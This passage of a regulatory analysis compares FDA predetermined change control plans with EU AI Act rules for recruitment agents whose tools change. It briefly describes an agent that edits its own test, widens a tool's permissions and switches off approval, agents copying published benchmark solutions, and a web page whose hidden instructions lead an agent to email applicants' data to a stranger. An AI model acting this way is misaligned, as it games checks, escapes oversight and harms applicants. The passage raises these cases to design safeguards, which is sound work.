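The FDA's first question partly addresses the worry that reassessment would delay security fixes. A vendor could release a security fix immediately if it checked that the fix had no other effect and recorded the check. This is narrower than a general exemption for routine updates.

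I would be more cautious about borrowing the European chart. Its question about closed-loop algorithms is useful because an employer makes a similar change when it stops requiring a recruiter to approve each email. But almost every connector is a new channel of interoperability, and treating each one as significant would put a calendar that handles only interview times in the same category as the performance-review database.

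The FDA's questions also need adapting, because the significant harm they cover is medical. An unfair job rejection doesn't normally cause medical harm, so a recruitment agent could pass the third question after almost any change. A version for recruitment would have to cover discrimination, privacy and the loss of a fair chance at a job.

The biggest difference is who controls the changes. The FDA's guidance is for manufacturers that intend to modify their own devices, and they can answer its questions before releasing an update. The recruitment vendor can't write a decision about a connector it has never heard of, and the employer that added the connector may not have the test results to write one itself.

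Medical devices also contain parts from other companies, but the manufacturer has more opportunity to notice when a part changes. In one of the FDA's examples, the supplier of a blood-oxygen sensor releases a new version, which sends a new version number to the patient monitor. The monitor's manufacturer has to update its own software before the two will work together, and can then ask whether the change needs new review. The recruitment agent's vendor gets no such signal when the document reader changes.

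The FDA's method compares a changed device with the version it last cleared, but CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool therefore has to establish the baseline itself.

The recruitment vendor also faces less outside scrutiny than device manufacturers do. FDA investigators inspect device manufacturers, and European notified bodies check changes to legacy devices during regular surveillance. The vendor carries out its own conformity assessment, and perhaps nobody outside the company will read its decisions unless a market surveillance authority asks for them.

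An agent may find and use a new service within a few seconds. Nobody can write a considered decision in that time, so the vendor has to decide beforehand which services the agent is allowed to use.

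## Advance approval of planned changes to medical devices

A medical device manufacturer in the United States can ask the FDA to review a change long before making it. The manufacturer describes the change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the change without the new submission that a significant change normally requires, as long as it follows the plan.

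The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning devices, whose makers often want to retrain their models as they get more data. In December 2022, Congress gave the plans a statutory basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### The statute and the guidance

Section 515C covers all kinds of devices, not just software. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a further application "shall not be required" for a change consistent with an approved plan. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal website, the FDA may approve a plan for a high-risk device "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". The natural reading is that the device must be good enough to sell as it is, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it.

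Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a competitor's 510(k) that relies on a changed device must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a competitor could base its device on a version the FDA had never examined.

The FDA's detailed recommendations for AI devices are in its non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), finalised that December. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the guidance stayed close to the 2023 draft, and that the most noteworthy difference was a title covering AI in general instead of only machine learning.

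The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The new version omits references to Biden-era AI policy, according to the consultancy The FDA Group (2025) in *RA/QA News Roll*. The FDA's web page summary of it, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts of a plan. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe a flowchart and example scenarios that were also in the December text.

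### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the manufacturer of the software discussed earlier, which rates possible tumours on lung scans, wants advance approval for three changes: retraining the model to reduce false alarms, accepting scans from two more models of scanner, and using the patient's age as an additional input.

The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should achieve. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the updates, and whether they will reach every customer or only certain sites. If different hospitals will get different versions, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify this. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so an entry such as "improve the model with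 new data" would be too vague.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, shown here with invented details for retraining the image reader.

| Component | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data management | Where new data come from, whether they represent the intended patients, how experts establish the right answer, and how the company keeps test data away from developers | Scans from eight hospitals, three of which supply only test data, with biopsy results or a panel of radiologists to settle each diagnosis |
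| Retraining | Which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining | Only the model that rates tumours, after every 5,000 new scans |
| Performance evaluation | Study design, measurements, acceptance criteria and statistical tests | Significantly fewer false alarms, and a detection rate no more than two percentage points below the original |
| Update procedures | Software checks, release, labelling, notice to users and monitoring | Release by the company's staff, with notes for radiologists and a count of missed cancers |

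A table in the plan should link every change to its methods. The three changes to the image reader could share some of the data rules, but the new scanners would need separate tests using their own scans.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For each change, it compares the original device with a version that has only that change, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For instance, adding the patient's age as an input might improve the image reader's average accuracy but make it less likely to flag tumours in young patients. If the manufacturer retrained the model at the same time, a better overall score could hide that problem.

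### How the acceptance criteria work

The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical patient monitor whose maker wants fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction, and the share of real emergencies the monitor detects must not fall below the original device's by more than a set margin, called a non-inferiority margin.

The image reader's margin is two percentage points. Suppose the original version finds 460 of 500 confirmed cancers (92%) and the retrained version finds 455 (91%), missing 15 that the original found and finding 10 that the original missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1. The change fails because the real loss could exceed two points, even though the observed loss is only one. With 2,000 cancers and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 1.98 points to a loss of 0.02,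 and the change would narrowly pass. The plan therefore needs to set the number of cancers in the test as well as the margin.

The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the latest release, because five updates that each lost one percentage point would lower the detection rate from 92% to 87%.

When the same test data is reused, developers who see the result of every attempt can also gradually learn what scores well, even if they never see the scans. The FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will prevent this.

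### Notice to users and rollback

A radiologist who is used to one version of the image reader may misjudge the next. The guidance therefore recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. It shouldn't describe planned changes that the user's version doesn't yet have, because that would be misleading.

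The FDA also wants its public summary of each device to include the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, apart from trade secrets. A hospital could then find out before buying the image reader that the manufacturer may add age as an input.

The guidance puts less emphasis on rollback. In a long list of questions to consider, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". Other questions cover whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on the new version. Rerunning old data matters because a rollback doesn't correct diagnoses that doctors have already made with the software. If an update to the image reader had missed cancers for a month, the manufacturer would need to find those patients' scans as well as roll back the update.

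### Which changes are suitable

A planned change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA lists three broad types of change that may be suitable: improvements in measured performance, changes to inputs or compatibility, and certain changes in use, such as tuning the device for a group of patients it already covers. The FDA also gives hypothetical examples to show the limits of each type.

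| Device | Change under the plan | Related change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Working with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using images from a thermal camera |
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | Claiming to predict a patient's deterioration before it begins |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

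The new submissions are necessary even when the technology performs well. The software in the feeding-tube example finds collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but detecting collapsed lungs requires a new submission because the plan didn't mention them.

A device must stay within its intended use because the FDA has to judge the changes before they are made. A new use brings risks that the original tests and the plan may not have covered. For example, if the maker of the skin-lesion software sold a version directly to patients, they could wrongly take a reassuring result as a reason not to see a doctor. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions a device is for, would also be hard to assess in advance. One possible exception is a change that specifies use with an additional device or component.

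The FDA's passage on inputs is the most relevant to connected software. The FDA allows a plan to cover new sources of the same kind of data, "limited modifications" for new kinds of data, and updates to compatible hardware, operating systems or cloud infrastructure. It gives age as an example of a new input.

The image reader's manufacturer could therefore probably plan to add age as an input. It could perhaps also plan to add smoking history, if it specified the format and tested the software with records from several hospitals. A plan to use "any relevant information in the patient's record" would be much harder to justify, because the manufacturer couldn't say in advance which data the model would receive and so couldn't write a test that covered them.

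A plan may also allow software to update itself. The FDA acknowledges that this is more complicated, and advises manufacturers to set boundaries on such updates and to discuss them with the agency before submitting the plan.

### When a change fails its tests or departs from the plan

The protocol should state that if a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a faulty disk corrupted the scans. But a manufacturer with a disappointing result has an incentive to find such a cause, so the record should include both the original result and the explanation.

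A manufacturer can also depart from the plan while making a change that the plan lists. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, as planned. But the manufacturer has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission even though the FDA authorised the modification.

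If a manufacturer releases a significant change that breaches the plan, the device would generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which exposes it to seizure or a court order. The manufacturer can still choose not to make a planned change, or send the FDA a new submission for it.

Because no outsider checks each change before release, the arrangement depends on the manufacturer's quality system. For the highest-risk devices, which go through premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturing methods or controls don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k), it may refuse the plan if failure to meet those rules could seriously endanger health.

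### Changing the plan itself

A manufacturer usually can't widen its plan without a new submission, because the FDA expects most amendments to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. The FDA can focus its review on what has changed, and a "Special 510(k)" may be enough if established methods exist for evaluating the amendment.

In a January 2025 webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that plans are optional and that each device should have only one authorised version of its plan. The FDA authorises a plan for a specific version of the device, so if the manufacturer significantly changes the device in a way the plan doesn't cover, it has to submit the plan again with the modified device. Adding a plan to a device that is already on sale also requires a new submission.

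These rules give manufacturers reason to draft the original plan carefully. But if a plan is deficient because it proposes too much, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

### How manufacturers have used these plans

Most AI devices still don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Of those 28 devices, 15 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. Manufacturers based in the United States made 17 of them.

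The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, so nearly all these companies must have written their plans using the draft. The share may well have risen since. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* gives a total of more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, many of which predate section 515C.

The count doesn't show how good the plans are or how often manufacturers have used them. Public summaries may not help much in judging the plans' quality. Of the 168 devices in the 2024 count, only 26 had summaries that reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 had summaries that reported their sex. Outsiders would often lack the baseline figures needed to check whether an update had made a device worse for some group.

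Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developer updated the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease whom it correctly rules out). The developer used each patient's data for only one of training, tuning or testing. It also compared subgroup results with those of the earlier version, to confirm that none had worsened by more than the permitted margin.

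This is close to what the guidance recommends, and it shows that a plan can support more than a minor correction. But Fibresolve's developer controlled the model, the training data and the release, so the case is weak evidence about software whose inputs come from products that other companies update.

### Generative AI and agents

At the webinar, an FDA staff member said that the guidance applies to generative AI devices but contains no specific recommendations for them, and encouraged manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency first. The December 2024 text doesn't mention AI agents. Its general rules would presumably apply to a device that could call outside tools, but its examples all concern software with a defined set of inputs and one main task.

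The agency later asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* lists the topics, which included how people interact with the devices and what should trigger a response to poor performance. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026, The FDA Group reported on a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about vision language models, which process both images and text. The company asked whether such a model is itself a device if its seller expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data, and whether it is a component or a finished product. Any plan for approving changes in advance depends on the answers. If the hospital makes the change, the manufacturer can't simply promise to follow a protocol on the hospital's behalf, and the FDA may not have authorised a device that the plan could cover.

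### Similar arrangements in other countries

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint guiding principles in 2023. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a manufacturer following these principles should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles resemble the FDA's guidance in outline but are much less detailed, and they don't give a manufacturer authorisation in all three countries. A company selling the image reader in Canada and the United States would still need each country's regulator to accept its plan.

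Japan introduced its own system, known as IDATEN, in 2020. The regulator confirms a manufacturer's change plan in advance, and the manufacturer then notifies the regulator before making each planned change. An American manufacturer normally only documents the change in its own quality system. The Japanese approach involves more paperwork, but the authorities know which version is on sale.

The main advantage of a predetermined change control plan is that the manufacturer and regulator agree on the tests before anyone knows the results. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on principles for such plans, argues that traditional approval is insufficient for AI because it is based on the assumption that a system will stay the same. This overstates the contrast, since manufacturers could always change a device by making a new submission.

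### The hospital with four connected systems

CERRE's full hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone. The hospital's information system passes results between them.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. Doctors use the score to plan the operation.
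- System B monitors the patient during surgery and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. It is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It sets tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff don't have to deal with too many false alarms.
- System D helps allocate intensive-care beds and decide when patients can go home. One of its inputs is System C's estimate of the probability of deterioration.

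System A's vendor then makes the planned update described earlier. It recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves the scores for elderly people.

But a given score now corresponds to a different group of patients. Although nobody has changed Systems B, C or D, Systems B and C may receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them, and an error in System C's estimate can pass to System D.

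Making System A more accurate could make a patient less safe. Suppose the old version rated almost everyone over 80 as high-risk, and the new version correctly rates a fit 82-year-old as low-risk because she is likely to survive surgery. System C therefore gives her the looser alarm thresholds, which its vendor tested almost entirely on younger patients. If her vital signs change less than a younger patient's would when she becomes ill, the alarm may come late. Meanwhile, System D might suggest moving her out of intensive care.

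### How far one product's plan can cover the others

A plan can cover a product's side of its connection to another product. The maker of the skin-lesion software can specify which cameras the software accepts and test a new phone against that specification. System C's vendor could specify which risk scores the system accepts and plan how to test its alarms when System A's scoring changes.

It is harder for System A's plan to cover what other products do with its output. One question in the FDA's guidance is whether the software needs testing in an "integrated environment", including where its output affects other devices. If System A's vendor answered this properly, it would test the new scores with Systems B and C before releasing them. However, the impact assessment in the guidance concentrates on the manufacturer's own device, including its other software and hardware, so a vendor could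 assess all of those thoroughly without looking at another company's alarms.

The vendor also may not know which products use its scores. Even if it knew, it couldn't reasonably test every combination of products and versions that hospitals use, and it has no authority to make System C's vendor cooperate.

System A could partly solve this problem by sending its version number with every score. System C could then detect an unfamiliar version and use its tighter thresholds for everyone until System C's vendor had tested the new scores. That would protect the 82-year-old but cause more false alarms, which the looser thresholds were meant to prevent. System A's vendor could avoid some of these false alarms by warning connected vendors in advance and supplying the old and new scores side by side for a few months.

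Only the hospital is certain to know which systems it has connected. It should therefore receive notice before System A changes, not just a revised manual afterwards, and be able to delay the update until someone has tested the systems together. A plan can require the notice and allow the delay, but unless the other vendors take part in the tests, approval of System A's plan is evidence only about System A.

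## Planning and testing tool changes in advance

The AI Act also lets a provider plan changes before sale, but its rules for doing so are only a few lines long. For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. The vendor of the recruitment agent would write, test and accept the plan as part of its own conformity assessment, whereas a US device manufacturer needs the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan.

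### What the Act allows

Article 43(4), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. For high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale, a change to the system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical file. A vendor that retrains its ranking model every month on new applications could use this exemption. According to CERRE, the effects of the learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

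Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes, including the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant as it changes. The duty to include signed and dated test reports, under point 2(g), also covers these changes. The provider therefore needs some evidence about a planned change before the system goes on sale.

The Act doesn't specify how much evidence is enough when a planned change adds a tool that doesn't exist yet. A cautious vendor would include test reports for a few tools of the planned kind and the procedure for testing later ones.

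### Whether the exemption covers added tools

On a narrow reading, the exemption doesn't cover tool changes. When an administrator connects a calendar, the agent learns nothing and the model's weights stay the same. Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, which doesn't fit a person switching on a connector. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions strictly.

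The wording allows a broader reading, because "continue to learn" describes the system, not the change. Once a system qualifies, the exemption covers planned "changes to the high-risk AI system and its performance", whether or not they result from learning. An agent that keeps notes from one vacancy to the next arguably continues to learn, so its planned tool changes would be exempt. Oddly, a vendor that clears the agent's memory after each vacancy would then lose the exemption, even though clearing it makes the agent easier to control.

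The general definition of a substantial modification offers a simpler route, which applies to every high-risk system and covers only changes "not foreseen or planned" in the initial conformity assessment. If the vendor described a class of calendar services and assessed the agent with them, connecting one of those services later is not a substantial modification, whether or not the agent learns. CERRE treats anticipated changes and the learning exemption as separate routes. Nannini and colleagues' view that an agent may choose from a documented and tested catalogue doesn't depend on the agent learning either.

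The exemption for learning systems is not redundant, even if the definition already excludes every planned change. A provider can't state exactly what a learning system will become, so the exemption confirms that a documented range of outcomes is enough. The legislators may have mentioned only learning systems to leave others out, but that reading would ignore the words "not foreseen or planned" for all other systems. This would depart further from the text than treating the exemption as a clarification.

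The general definition therefore probably leads to the same result for tools. It also suits customers' connectors better, because a vendor can foresee that employers will connect their own calendars but doesn't determine which ones or when. No court has confirmed this reading, so the vendor should still meet the stricter conditions of the exemption by placing the plan under point 2(f) and attaching the test reports.

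Both routes depend on the initial assessment, so the vendor can't add a new kind of tool to the plan a year later and treat it as foreseen. The vendor would need a new assessment with a wider plan. A planned change can also make the agent non-compliant without counting as a substantial modification, for example if it causes the agent to discriminate against older applicants.

If a system has a certificate from a notified body, Annex VII requires the provider to tell that body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, with no express exception for planned changes. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider should ask beforehand which planned changes it still has to report.

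### How much the surrounding software matters

To write a plan, a vendor needs a rough idea of how much a new tool could disrupt an agent it has already tested. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and it is more mixed than the best-known figures suggest.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Mobile*, gave agents 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, completed 12% of the tasks in the Cursor harness and 2% in OpenCode. That difference, six tasks against one, would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a standard paired test, whether or not the one task was among the six. GPT-5.1 did better in OpenCode, where it completed 6% of the tasks, than in Cursor, where it completed 2%. The graders checked only the text of the code changes and did not run the app.

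The increase from 43 to 72 complete solutions on 169 tasks comes from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis ran Qwen3.6, a small model with openly available weights, in two configurations of the same harness. One kept the whole task history in the model's context and stopped when the context was full. The other shortened old tool results, intervened when the model repeated itself and handled some predictable command problems.

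This is much better evidence of cause and effect, but it applies to a tight context limit of 20,480 tokens (words or parts of words). When Lewis raised the limit to 262,144 tokens, the two configurations solved 102 and 101 tasks. Three other models also did better with the package under the tight limit. Lewis ran each task only once per configuration and didn't separate the effects of the package's parts.

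Lewis changed how the harness managed context, not which tools it offered. The result is still relevant to connectors because their definitions and outputs also use up context. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions in Claude Code, a popular coding harness. That would fill about four-fifths of Lewis's smaller limit before the model had read anything about its task.

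Liu and Han also provide the best counter-evidence, because they repeated runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in three harnesses. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. When they removed the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score.

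There were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently in part because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for a third. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, and the model 2.7%.

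Harnesses with similar scores can behave differently. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, but a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models tested. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* reports a more extreme case.

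Two harnesses in the 2026 paper solved almost the same number of software issues with a Qwen model, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Judging by Liu and Han's reruns, some of those differences would probably appear even if the same harness ran twice.

The closest evidence on adding a connector comes from two teams that had to remove web access. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once the team blocked GitHub. Web access had raised the scores by letting the agents copy solutions instead of working them out. Web search could similarly bring the recruitment agent's rankings closer to recruiters' choices by giving it information the vendor never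 meant it to use.

On safety, Gertler and colleagues caution that the more than 100-fold difference OpenAI reported in 2026 doesn't establish a general effect of harnesses.

Older comparisons often found bigger effects on performance. By 2024, researchers had raised GPT-4's score on a set of programming tasks from 2.7% to 28.3% by replacing an early harness with an optimised one. Current models seem to depend less on an optimised harness.

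None of these studies measured bias, privacy or the treatment of job applicants, but they offer a vendor some practical lessons. Test results apply only to the model tested, so the vendor should repeat the tool tests for each new model version. The vendor should also run the unchanged agent twice to see how much its results vary without a tool change, and check which sources the agent used as well as its score. Small tests miss many differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

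### A tool-change plan for the recruitment agent

Gertler and colleagues propose that the description of a harness list the parts that may change and those that may not, and state who can authorise changes and what enforces the limits. A tool-change plan can follow the same structure. The invented plan below covers two kinds of change. Its numerical limits are illustrative, since the Act doesn't set any.

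| | Calendar services that an employer connects | New releases of the document reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissible class | Services that find free times and book, move or cancel interviews. They receive only the applicant's name and the interview time, and the agent uses one calendar at a time. | Releases from the current supplier that accept the same file types and return the same fields |
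| Excluded actions | Writing notes, attaching files, reading the details of other meetings | Scoring applicants, looking them up elsewhere, keeping CVs after returning a summary |
| Tests | 300 varied scheduling tasks with the other three tools connected, plus attempts at every excluded action | The old release twice and the new release once on the same CVs, with at least 1,000 CVs from each group the vendor compares |
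| Acceptance limits | No excluded action succeeds, and no booking has the wrong person or time | Shortlisting decisions differ between releases by at most two percentage points more than between the two old runs. For each group, the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than three points in the shortlisting rate. |
| Approver | The vendor's head of testing adds the service to the catalogue. The employer's administrator can then connect it. | The vendor's head of testing and its risk manager both sign |
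| Rollback | The harness reconnects the previous calendar, and a recruiter checks all upcoming interviews | The harness returns to the old release. The vendor reruns the affected rankings, and recruiters review the rejections. |

As with the image reader's cancer tests, the number of cases affects the result. Suppose 10% of the applicants in a group move on or off the shortlist under the new release, with equal numbers moving each way. With 1,000 CVs, the confidence interval extends about two points on either side of zero and the release passes, but with 100 CVs it extends about six points and the release fails.

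The plan should also list its own tests, the tools' permissions and the approval rules among the parts that the agent may not change. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access and then switches off approval for that tool. Each step might look minor on its own. The vendor therefore needs to enforce these limits in software that the agent can't edit.

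The plan could cover two of the five changes in the recruitment example, the vendor's calendar update (if the updated tool stays within the limits for calendars) and the new version of the document reader. The reader is harder to cover because another company runs it. If that company replaces the old version on its servers, the agent will be using the new one before the vendor can test it, and the vendor will have nothing to roll back to. The contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of new releases and to keep the old version running for, say, 60 days.

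The performance-review database, web search and the video service are outside the plan, so the harness should block them until the vendor has assessed them. If someone connects one anyway, the vendor has to apply the rest of the test for a substantial modification to that change.

### How many tests the combinations need

Testing each tool alone is not enough, because one tool's output can influence how the agent uses another. The number of combinations grows quickly, since n tools form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

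| | Four tools | Seven tools | New combinations | Runs at 300 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 6 | 21 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Groups of three | 4 | 35 | 31 | 9,300 |
| All combinations of two or more | 11 | 120 | 109 | 32,700 |

If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the probability that 300 independent runs all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, the vendor can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the same bound.

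This confidence applies to each pair separately. If all 15 new pairs had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass its test would be about 53%, assuming the tests are independent. To be 95% confident about all 15 pairs together, the vendor would need about 568 runs for each, or 8,520 in total.

Computing for 4,500 runs might cost about $1,800, based on the roughly $0.40 per attempt that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on Liu and Han's hard programming tasks. A recruitment task might cost more or less. Checking the results could cost far more, since a person spending three minutes on each run would need 225 hours. Software can check whether an email went to the right address, but judging whether a rejection was fair is harder to automate.

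The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Running the same ten CVs 30 times each shows how consistently the agent handles those ten applicants, but reveals little about how it would handle others.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, since it would mean about 100 failures among 10,000 applicants. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure per combination, or 45,000 for the 15 new pairs. For a failure such as emailing the wrong person, having the harness check every recipient makes more sense than relying on a statistical test of the model's behaviour.

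Testing tools in pairs can also miss dangers that require three tools. A web page might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to look up other applicants in the database and email their details to a stranger. This attack requires web search, the database and email, so testing any two of them would not reveal it.

A vendor can avoid much of this work by limiting which tools customers can combine. If it sells the seven tools only as a fixed set, 300 runs without a failure, all with the seven tools connected, put an upper limit of about 1% on the overall failure rate for the kinds of task tested. But some pairs of tools may rarely operate together in those runs, so the vendor should check which tools the agent used and write extra tests for risky pairs that hardly appeared. The vendor can also separate tools. If the harness allows web search only in a task with no access to applicants'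 records or email, the attack above can't happen through those tools.

### A broad plan or a narrow one

A broad plan is commercially attractive because employers can connect more services without becoming providers, and the vendor can improve its tools without repeating the conformity assessment. It may also be safer. If the permitted list is too short, recruiters may copy CVs by hand into outside services, where neither the vendor nor the employer can see what happens to them.

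A broad plan may cover tool combinations that nobody has tested. An authority could reasonably conclude that the vendor had only mentioned such a combination in the file and had not foreseen it in the conformity assessment, in which case the plan would fail when the vendor needed it. If the authority accepted the plan, the vendor would remain responsible for the compliance of an agent whose tools its customers had chosen.

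A narrow plan is easier to support with evidence, but every tool outside it needs a separate decision and perhaps a new assessment. This extra work is lighter for the recruitment vendor, because it does its own assessment of the agent and can probably reuse some earlier tests. There is more reason to write a broad plan when reassessment means waiting for a notified body, although Annex VII may require the provider to report the planned changes anyway.

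The plan can safely be broader if the harness enforces limits on which tools can be connected together. Suppose the vendor wants to offer ten calendar services. If employers could connect any number of them alongside the other three tools, the 13 tools would form 78 pairs and 8,178 combinations of two or more. Because the plan allows only one calendar at a time, the vendor has ten full configurations to test, which takes 3,000 runs. It can then add similar calendars under the same procedure, at 300 runs each.

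The same approach wouldn't work for sources of information about applicants. Two staff databases may look the same to the harness even though one holds sales figures and the other holds managers' opinions, and limiting data formats wouldn't reveal the difference in bias. If enough employers want to use performance reviews, the vendor would do better to assess a separate version of the agent with a database of those reviews. If employers will also use that version to evaluate existing staff, the vendor would do better to include this in its intended purpose.

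## Keeping a record of the tools as the system runs

A tool-change plan sets out which tools an agent may have. The vendor needs a record made at the time to find out which tools the agent actually had when it ranked a particular applicant. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs, but it doesn't explicitly require the logs to list the available tools.

### What the logs must cover

Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

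- identifying situations that could make it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or could result in a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12's reference to substantial modification provides the best legal argument for recording tool changes. Connecting the staff performance-review database can be a substantial modification, so a recruitment agent that can't log the connection arguably fails Article 12. Logging every tool call, which the vendor could offer as a defence, may not be enough, because the database would appear in the log only when the agent first used it. That could be weeks after HR connected it, and the entry might not show what else the agent could do with it.

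The Act lists what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, gives a similar list as the minimum for logging in general. A recruitment vendor that relied on that list could keep no record of the agent's tools. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

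Two standards should eventually provide more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), by a co-author of the paper by Nannini and colleagues, reported that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The German technology association VDE explains that the European draft distinguishes changes to internal factors, such as data and performance, from those to external factors, such as users and the environment. An employer's connector could plausibly fit either.

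### How long to keep the logs

Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP gives the same minimum for deployers, citing Article 26(6).

Whoever hosts the recruitment agent, whether the vendor or the employer, will hold most of its logs. When a recruiter adds web search through a personal account, the search company may hold the fullest record of the searches. An authority can require the provider to hand over logs only if the provider controls them.

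Six months is short for recruitment, because a rejected applicant may complain after that. The vendor could delete the contents of applications when data protection law requires it, but keep the list of tools and permissions with the technical file for ten years. The list contains little personal data, so the vendor can justify keeping it longer.

### What a log of tool calls leaves out

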